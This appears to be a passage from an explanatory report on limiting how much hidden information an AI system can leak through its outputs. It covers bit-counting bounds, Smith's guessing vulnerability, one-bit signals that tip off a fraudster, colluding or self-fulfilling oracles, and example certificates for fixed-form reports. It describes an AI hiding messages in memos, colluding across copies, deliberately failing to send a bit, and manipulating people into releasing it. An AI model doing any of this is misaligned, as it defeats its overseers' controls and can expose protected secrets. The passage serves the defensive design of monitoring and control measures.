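The assessor can add the bits from each output because, if each output has N possibilities, a series of T outputs has at most N^T, and log₂(N^T) is T × log₂ N. This limit holds even if the system remembers what it sent before and adjusts later outputs, since that doesn't create any new combinations. It also holds if readers choose their questions in response to earlier answers. For any fixed way of choosing the questions, the answers determine what the readers ask, so there are still at most N^T different conversations.

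The total is an upper limit, and some series of outputs leak much less. *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) compares two ways of asking about a secret number. A password checker tests whether a guess is exactly right, while a comparison tests whether the secret is larger than the guess. Each answer is yes or no, so it carries at most one bit. If the secret is one of 1,024 equally likely numbers, ten well-chosen comparisons always identify it. Ten password attempts have only 11 possible results (success on one of the ten, or failure on all of them), so they raise the chance of naming the number to 11 in 1,024, or about 1%. An AI system could leak the number with an encoding as efficient as the comparisons, so the assessor should use the full total.

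The assessor must also decide which outputs to count together. Gligor warns that several senders and receivers can use covert channels in parallel, and that analyzing each channel separately misses the combined bandwidth. If the purchasing and finance departments receive different forms but can forward them to each other, both sets count toward the same total. Forms from a second copy of the system also count if they reach the same people, since the two copies could send different halves of a secret.

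The total should also include earlier outputs. If the system already knew the secret when it wrote an unrestricted memo last month, it may have sent the whole secret in that memo.

### How much a few bits help someone guess a secret

Smith measures the risk to a secret by its vulnerability, which is the chance that a reader who guesses as well as possible gets it right in one attempt. Before seeing any output, the best guess is the likeliest value. If S is the secret and P(s) the probability that it has the value s,

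V(S) = the largest P(s)

This is the quantity inside the logarithm of min-entropy, so a secret with vulnerability 2^-128 has 128 bits of min-entropy.

Now suppose the reader sees an output o, which the system produces with probability P(o | s) when the secret is s. The best guess is the value of s that makes P(s) × P(o | s) largest, and that product is the probability that the output appears and the guess is right. Adding up over all the outputs gives the reader's overall chance:

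V(S | O) = Σ over o of the largest P(s) × P(o | s)

No term in the sum is larger than V(S), because P(o | s) can't be more than 1. With N possible outputs, this gives the same limit as the earlier counting argument for canonical forms:

V(S | O) ≤ N × V(S) = 2^b × V(S), where b = log₂ N

So b bits can raise the chance of guessing a secret by at most a factor of 2^b. This holds for any distribution of the secret, and whether or not the system chooses its outputs at random. It also holds for a reader with a key that is independent of the secret, because the argument works for each possible key separately. Smith proves that the leak is exactly log₂ N bits when the secret is uniformly random, the output depends only on the secret, and every output can occur.

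For a uniformly random 128-bit encryption key and forms that carry 10 bits each, the limits are:

| Forms | Total bits | Highest possible chance of guessing the key in one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2^-118 |
| 4 | 40 | 2^-88 |
| 8 | 80 | 2^-48 |
| 12 | 120 | 2^-8, or 1 in 256 |
| 13 | 130 | 1 |

Thirteen forms can hold the entire key. Fewer could still put the key at risk, because a reader may get more than one guess. With m guesses, the chance of success is at most m times the figure in the table. If the reader has a file encrypted with the key, they can test guesses against it on a computer without anyone noticing. After eight forms have revealed 80 bits of the key, 2^48 possibilities remain, and a computer that tests a billion keys per second would try them all in just over three days.

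The bound is much less useful for secrets that are easy to guess. If a customer has a 5% chance of defaulting on a loan, even one bit can reveal whether they will default, and a bound that allows a factor of 1,024 rules nothing out. A certificate that limits the leakage of an encryption key may therefore give no protection to the facts in the company's accounts.

Smith argues for this measure because limits on average information can conceal a serious risk. His example, scaled to a 128-bit secret, compares two programs. The first prints the whole secret when the secret's last three bits are zero and otherwise prints the number 1. The second always prints the last 17 bits. By Shannon's measure, the first leaks about 16.2 bits and the second leaks 17, so the first appears slightly safer. But the first program reveals the entire secret one time in eight, while someone who sees the second program's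 output has only a 2^-111 chance of guessing the secret. The limit on hidden bits in a perfectly paraphrased memo, H(G), is also a Shannon average, so it can't replace b in the guessing bound.

### What one bit can do

A bit can stand for anything the sender and reader have agreed on. If they have agreed that "wait" means "sell the shares today", a form containing "wait" is enough to send that instruction. The number of bits limits how many instructions the system can choose between, but not how much damage each would do.

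A one-bit message can have a large effect even when it leaks almost no information by Smith's measure. Suppose auditors check a company's invoices on 99 days out of 100. An employee would gain $10,000 by submitting a false invoice on an unchecked day, but would lose $100,000 on a checked one. Without further information, a false invoice costs the employee an average of $98,900, so an employee motivated by money would not submit one. If the AI system knows the auditors' plans and sends one hidden bit a day, the employee can submit false invoices only on unchecked days and gain $10,000 each time.

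The bit has hardly changed the employee's ability to guess. The employee could already be right 99% of the time by always guessing that the auditors would check, and with the bit is right every time. The vulnerability has gone up by a factor of about 1.01, or less than 0.015 bits. But the employee cares about knowing when it is safe to act. Smith makes a similar point about the program that reveals the whole secret one time in eight. If a wrong guess sets off an alarm, this program may be worse than one that always narrows the secret to eight possibilities, because its reader knows when to guess.

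So a small b shows that the system can't leak a long secret or send detailed instructions that the reader doesn't already have, but it doesn't show that the system is harmless.

### Low-bandwidth oracles

AI safety researchers have also proposed limiting a system's answers to reduce the harm it can do openly. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) worry that a very capable system would manipulate people into releasing it, and they assume that at least one possible output would succeed. Their low-bandwidth oracle can therefore choose only from a list of answers that its designers know or strongly suspect to be safe. In the extreme case, it can say only "yes" or "no". For more general questions, the designers might estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter answers.

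Estimating a safe message length seems reasonable for manipulation, since it is hard to persuade someone of anything with five bits. But a message that relies on a prior agreement can be as short as one bit, so the designers have no safe length to estimate in that case.

Answers that are safe individually can also be dangerous together. In an example from Armstrong and O'Rourke, the designers are confident that any 5-bit message is safe but need to choose among 1,024 answers. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five, but the two might collude to produce a dangerous 10-bit message. Armstrong and O'Rourke would therefore check the first oracle's answer, reward that oracle and shut it down before asking the second. A single oracle asked repeatedly must care only about the reward for its next answer. If the rewards work as intended, this removes the motive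 to collude, but it doesn't reduce the number of possible messages, so the assessor must still count 10 bits.

Another objection is that an answer can make itself true. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* simulates a company whose profit, once a forecast is published, becomes 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 earns 7.8 if the oracle predicts 6. An oracle rewarded for accuracy would do better to predict 10.5, which would come true because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that an oracle with a lot of freedom in its phrasing may choose words that turn an answer into a self-fulfilling prophecy. People who ask about future risks want a warning that leads them to prevent what it predicts.

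Limiting a system to a short list of answers stops it from choosing its own wording, but its answers can still be self-fulfilling. If it reports that a supplier is about to fail, customers may leave and cause the failure. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking a low-bandwidth oracle only questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone reads it. Many of the questions managers care about most don't meet this condition, because managers ask them in order to act on the answers.

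Their alternative, the counterfactual oracle, gets a reward only when a random event hides its answer from everyone and an automatic system scores it later. In the simulation, it learns to predict 6, the profit the company would make if nobody saw the forecast. This oracle can give answers of any length, so its design doesn't limit the number of hidden bits. Its safety depends on the oracle pursuing only its reward, much as the safety of Christiano's yes-or-no scheme did.

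*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) repeats an older argument by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom that isolating an oracle gives little assurance if its aims conflict with its users'. It adds that building one oracle is evidence that others could exist. Readers might then combine answers from several oracles, and an assessor who sees only one oracle's answers can't count the total bits.

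### Four certificates for the example memo

The assessor can now say what each defence would justify in a certificate for the 400-token memo about the late shipment:

| Defence | Claim | Assumptions | Hidden bits that remain | Cost to managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | These detectors found none of the methods they can detect | The detectors perform as they did in tests | About 400 for a skilled sender; at most about 6,600 | Delays from false alarms |
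| Paraphrase | The rewriter kept the meaning and replaced the wording | The rewriter is trustworthy, and the old wording doesn't influence the new | About 20 for a skilled sender; no useful proven maximum | Some precision, and occasional errors of fact |
| Fixed form | Readers see one of 1,024 forms | A trusted program prints the form at a fixed time, and the system has no other channel | At most 10 | The system's reasons, and any cause or advice not on the form |
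| Unique answer | Readers see the one correct answer or a standard failure notice | The question is fixed, only one answer can pass a trusted check, and the result appears at a fixed time | At most 1 | Every question with more than one acceptable answer |

The figures of 400 and 20 are what a skilled sender could reliably get through in the example, so they aren't maximums. For inspection, the only firm maximum comes from counting every possible 400-token text. The same maximum applies to a paraphrased memo of that length. A perfect paraphraser would lower the maximum to the logarithm of the number of possible meanings, but nobody knows how to count those.

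Even when a question has only one correct answer, the system can send one bit by giving or withholding that answer. Suppose managers ask how many days late a shipment was, and a trusted program checks the answer against the delivery record. The system can't choose a different number, but it can fail on purpose, and readers would see the failure notice. The program could prevent this by working out the number itself, which would reduce the limit to zero bits but make the AI system unnecessary. The method is more useful for problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as listing the prime factors of a large number in increasing order.

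This one-bit limit applies only to information the system adds by choice. The number of days also comes from the company's records, and the answer openly reveals it to a reader who didn't know it. Smith notes that his definitions need extending to deal with information a program is allowed to reveal. Until an assessor has such an extension, the certificate should list separately what the correct answer discloses.

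### Correcting a certificate that claims too much

Imagine that the system sends one form a week and the assessor signs this certificate:

> Three detectors found nothing suspicious in the system's forms, and each form carries at most 10 bits. We therefore certify that the forms contain no hidden messages and cannot reveal the company's 128-bit encryption key.

Both conclusions are wrong. Three detectors can't rule out an undetectable message, and the system could use all 10 bits of every form for hiding one. The limit of 10 bits does protect the key if there is only one form, but the certificate sets no limit on the number of forms, and thirteen of them can carry the whole key. A more careful version would be:

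> From 1 to 28 February, readers will receive four forms from the system. Every Monday at 9:00, a trusted program prints one of the 1,024 forms on the attached list. If the system sends no valid entries, the program prints form 1. Together the four forms carry at most 40 bits, whatever key a reader holds. The company generated its 128-bit encryption key at random on 1 February, after the system's last output before these forms. Someone who learns about the key only from these forms has at most a 2^-88 chance of guessing it in one try. These limits assume that the program works as specified and that the system has no other way to reach the readers. We do not certify that the advice in the forms is honest or that 40 bits are harmless.

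The corrected certificate doesn't mention the detectors, because they have no effect on either limit. The assessor could report the detectors' results separately as evidence against the use of crude methods. Managers also need to know that form 1 may mean the system gave no answer.

The count in the March certificate can't restart from zero if the key is still in use. By the end of March, readers would have eight forms and up to 80 bits, which could leave few enough possible keys for a computer to search in days. The company can avoid this by generating a new key at the start of each month. It can't replace a customer's medical history or a plan to close a factory, so the assessor has to keep adding up the bits for as long as such information remains sensitive.
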